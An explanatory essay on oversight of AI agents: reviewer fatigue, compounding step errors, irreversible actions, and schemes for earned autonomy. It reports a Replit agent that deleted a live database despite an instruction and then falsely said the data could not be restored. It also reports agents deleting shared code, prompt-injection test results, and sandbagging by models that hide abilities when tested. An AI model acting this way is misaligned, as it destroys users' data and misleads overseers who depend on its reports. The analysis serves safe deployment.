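The reduction in harm also depends on how many more actions the agents then take. In the experiment, 86% of dangerous commands got past the testers and 11% got past the classifier, about one eighth as many. If users respond by running eight times as many actions, perhaps with several agents at once, total harm returns to its original level. With the 17% miss rate, five times as many actions would be enough. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, far less than either increase, though it doesn't publish the number of actions behind those changes.

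### Reviewing only the finished work

Some companies have moved the check to the end of the task. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro has agents run research overnight and return finished code changes for people to review in the morning. This makes better use of a reviewer's attention than dozens of separate approval prompts. Users also seem to take approving a plan more seriously than approving a single action. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions, although some will have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because it contained a mistake.

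This arrangement depends on reviewers keeping up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the product. Output per person reached the target in the tenth month. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools and kept rising with experience. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

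The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and the added ones were larger. If a reviewer's hours stay the same, doubling the number of changes cuts the time for each from, say, 20 minutes to 10. Within months, automated reviewers covered more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after release. This is encouraging, but with twice as many changes, a constant share means twice as many reversals. Reversals and fixes also reflect only the faults that somebody found. If reviewers read less carefully, some faults may stay in the code for years, and the study followed the company for only ten months after the order. The company supplied AI tools without usage limits, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an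 upper bound than to an industry average.

Reduced review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. The share of changes reviewed by a person other than the author stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI use. For the heaviest users of automation, it fell from about 50% before coding agents appeared to below 30%. Because these users' work was already reviewed less often, automation explains only part of the difference. This group seems to have moved to exception oversight without anyone deciding that the conditions for it had been met.

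### Small errors over many steps

An agent's task usually takes many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, then

**chance that the whole task succeeds = pⁿ**

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
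| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

If a single wrong step is enough to fail a task, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail most 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

Correlation between errors usually makes the success rate higher than this formula gives. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. It still gets 99% of steps right, but it completes 99% of tasks instead of the formula's 37%. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on software engineering, uses the formula but calls it an upper bound, because errors are often correlated and can set off further errors. However, later errors don't change the formula's result, since the first one already makes the task fail. The true success rate for 100 steps could be anywhere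 from zero to 99%, depending on how the errors cluster, so companies need to measure how often agents complete whole tasks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants and tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got all four questions in a group right only 86% of the time on average.

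The drop is roughly what the formula predicts, since four independent answers that are each 96% to 98% likely to be right would all be right 85% to 92% of the time. The errors therefore seem to be scattered, not concentrated in a few questions that the models always get wrong. The best five models got at least one answer right in every group.

Scattered errors are easier to correct if something can tell right answers from wrong ones. If each of 100 steps succeeds 97% of the time, an agent without checks completes about 5% of tasks. If a perfect check detects each failed step and the agent retries it once, the chance of failing a step falls to 0.03 × 0.03, or about one in 1,100, and the agent completes 91% of tasks. The reliability of the finished work can depend more on the check than on the model.

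In Google's exam, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped models much less than it did with text. If an office agent that works by looking at screenshots and clicking buttons misreads a figure, it may therefore misread it again when it checks its work.

### What an agent can destroy

Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). But if each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

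The low share also suggests that permission prompts would be better reserved for irreversible actions. An agent would then interrupt its user about once in every 125 actions, and people might read such rare requests more carefully than the tester who has just approved 50 harmless ones. Software would still have to recognise the irreversible actions, and agents make mistakes in doing so. Anthropic lists misjudging how far an action's effects reach as one cause of dangerous behaviour, as when an agent treats a shared resource as its own. The company's own agents have deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and have tried to alter the structure of a live database.

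The best-known loss happened in July 2025, when an agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

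Lemkin's instruction was the only thing protecting the data, and an instruction only makes a mistake less likely. An agent without write access to the live database could not have deleted it, however badly it misunderstood. Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating test data from live data automatically. The agent also gave a false report. Whoever assesses the damage needs evidence from the system itself, because an agent that causes a fault may describe it wrongly.

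*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of banks' AI agents into 12 classes, mainly by how reversible they are. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, blocking a card is partly reversible, and sending a payment is irreversible. Changing who has access to a system is worse still, because it can increase the damage from later mistakes. Based on actions alone, the paper rates a fully autonomous agent that can only read data as less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. The ranking could change if the data are sensitive, since a leak is also irreversible.

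### Why code came first

Software development accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field for more than a few per cent. One reason is that programmers built the tools first for themselves. Another is that software already had most of the supporting infrastructure that agents need:

- **Tests.** A program can run thousands of automatic tests in minutes, after every change. Nothing similar exists for a letter to a client or a proposal for a reorganisation.
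- **Logs.** Programmers' tools record every change, who made it and often why. In an office, much of the reasoning behind a decision is in conversations.
- **Rollback.** A team can return to yesterday's version of a program, and can try a new version on a few users first. Nobody can unsend a contract or make a customer forget a wrong price.

These advantages are limited to what the tests cover. A program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing, especially if the agent also wrote the tests. The advantages also mostly disappear once the code runs on live data, as Lemkin's case shows.

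Office work will probably need its own equivalents of the checks used in coding. A company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, have the agent propose changes to a customer's record before making them, or compare payments with purchase orders. Each of these checks covers one kind of task, whereas a coding agent can use a project's existing tests to check almost any change to the project.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, not just Claude Code, its app for programmers. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode everywhere, but the results it published were for Claude Code. A classifier that recognises dangerous commands may be equally good at recognising unwise emails, but the experiment with 1,053 testers did not measure that.

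### New models, open-ended tasks and silent failures

Older automation rarely changed as quickly as AI agents do. A lift controller or an autopilot might run the same design for decades, whereas Anthropic released three leading models in about five months during the study by He and colleagues. An agent's record from the spring may therefore describe a different model from the one it runs on in the autumn. The classifier that checks the agent also runs on a model, so it can change too.

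An updated model can make new mistakes on particular tasks even though it is usually better overall, so the old model's record is not necessarily a cautious estimate of how the new one will perform. The company using the agent may not know that its supplier has updated the model, in which case it has no reason to repeat its tests.

The operating domain is also much harder to define. A robotaxi's software can check whether the car is inside its permitted district. An office agent has to judge from ordinary language whether it should handle a request, and that judgement may be as fallible as the rest of its work. Hsu and colleagues identified 52 kinds of work for agents in finance alone and expect the list to grow. They want each agent to stop or ask for help when a request falls outside its tested domain.

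An agent may also encounter prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each on several agents in July 2026.

| Agent and model | Successful attacks without automatic checks | With automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
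| Claude Code, three Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result is little evidence of whether the checks help, because the percentage implies about two successes in 2,160 attempts without them, and the difference between two and none could easily be chance. The OpenAI result is better evidence that automatic checks help, since successes fell from 137 to 42 in 720 attempts. The test is weak evidence of which company's product is safer today, because Anthropic commissioned it and OpenAI had released a new version of its checks by the time the results came out. Real attackers also adapt to defences, so the rate of successful attacks can rise even if the agent does not change.

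Perhaps the least familiar problem is that an agent can do worse work than it is capable of without showing any sign of it. AI safety researchers call this "sandbagging" and worry especially about a model that can tell when someone is testing it and hides its abilities.

Sandbagging would affect two terms of the expected-harm formula. The failure rate would depend on how the model interprets the situation, so test results might not apply to real work. The probability of catching a failure would be low because poor work can look like an honest attempt at a hard problem. A useful test would give the agent the same task under different descriptions and compare the results, since reading each answer separately would not reveal a difference in performance.

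### Proposals for earned autonomy

Many researchers want agents to earn more freedom by showing that they work well. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe four stages, from an assistant that only recommends to an agent that acts alone within set policies. They say that "demonstrated reliability" should decide when an agent advances, but do not specify how much reliability is needed, over how many tasks, or who should judge it. Their example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is hypothetical.

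Hsu and colleagues propose a "profile", which is much closer to something a bank could test. It is a claim that one particular agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated domain, with stated permissions and safeguards. The evidence can be the bank's own description, its own tests or tests by an independent assessor. The profile's overall assurance rating is that of the weakest of its four parts. The claim expires after a set period, and normally lapses sooner if the bank gives the agent riskier permissions or changes the model in a way that could affect the results.

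Under their most useful rule, an agent belongs in the tier where people approve every important action only if the records show those people spending time on approvals and sometimes editing or rejecting what it proposes. Otherwise the bank has to classify it one tier higher, as an agent that acts alone and asks for help. By that rule, much of the manual approval in Claude Code would not have counted as manual.

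To measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, a bank would occasionally insert a wrong but harmless proposal and block it before it took effect. If a reviewer caught 29 of these in a row, the bank could be 95% confident that the reviewer would catch at least 90% of similar mistakes. Bainbridge's objection that artificial failures destroy trust in the machine matters less here, because reviewers who approve almost everything would do better to trust it a little less.

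Hsu and colleagues require banks to set minimum results before testing begins, but give no figures. This is partly deliberate, because the profile is meant to describe the safeguards a bank has chosen and leave the choice to the bank and its regulators. An agent that sends payments needs a different minimum from one that sorts alerts. But two banks could set very different minimums and both describe their agents as reliable.

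In a "self-driving" laboratory, an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework by researchers at several Chinese institutions, puts a separate safety system between the plan and the equipment. The safety system simulates each operation and lets the robots act only if the predicted result stays within fixed limits. In one example, the AI proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicted that the temperature would rise far beyond what the cooling could handle, so the safety system rejected the plan, and the AI changed it to add the catalyst over 30 minutes.

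While the equipment is running, a rule keeps it away from the limit. For temperature, one simple version is

**fastest permitted rise = γ × (limit − current temperature)**

where γ sets how cautious the rule is. With a limit of 100°C and γ at 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm by 2°C a minute at 80°C but only 0.5°C a minute at 95°C. At the limit it may not warm at all. When the AI's command would break the rule, the controller makes the smallest correction that keeps it.

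This protection works even if the AI is unreliable, but it requires accurate sensors, enough cooling and a correct model of the chemistry. In one automated synthesis, an unwanted by-product had exactly the same mass as the intended product, so the instrument checking the result could not tell them apart and the system continued with the wrong material. The framework proposes counting safety incidents per hour of operation, but sets no incident rate below which a laboratory may give its AI more freedom.

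Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, doubt that a single ladder of autonomy makes sense. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners and concluded that an organisation's safeguards should fit the authority it gives its AI, and that a higher level is not always better. One practitioner, who designs driver-assistance systems, cited a failure rate of one in 100 million hours, a figure from the rules for car electronics. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, which no coding or office agent could complete before its model changed.

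Legion's 98% gate in Utah is more specific than any of these proposals, despite its small sample. None of the proposals states a threshold that a company could defend by showing how much harm it allows. A company can, however, calculate one from the way it does the work today:

**highest acceptable failure rate = present harm per action ÷ ((1 − catch probability) × damage per failure)**

Suppose employees who edit customer records make one mistake per 5,000 edits, and each mistake causes £500 of permanent damage, an average of 10p per edit. If an agent's mistakes are equally costly but a check catches 80% of them, the agent can make at most one mistake per 1,000 edits without causing more damage than the employees (0.10 ÷ (0.2 × 500) = 1/1,000). By the rule of three, 3,000 edits without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the agent is within this limit. Without the check, the limit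 would be one mistake per 5,000 edits, and the agent would need 15,000 edits without a mistake.

These have to be edits that can do the damage. If only 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, it would have to take about 375,000 actions in ordinary use to make 3,000 irreversible ones. A company could collect the evidence faster, and without risk to customers, by having the agent propose irreversible changes while employees continue to make them, then comparing the agent's proposals with the employees' changes.

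If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the agent needs about 33 relevant edits a day to provide enough evidence of its reliability before the next replacement. A busy customer-service department could manage that. A bank that sends regulators 20 filings a month could not, because even 60 faultless filings in three months would show only that the failure rate was below about 5%. A person should keep approving each filing, and the bank should plant errors to check that the person is still reading them.
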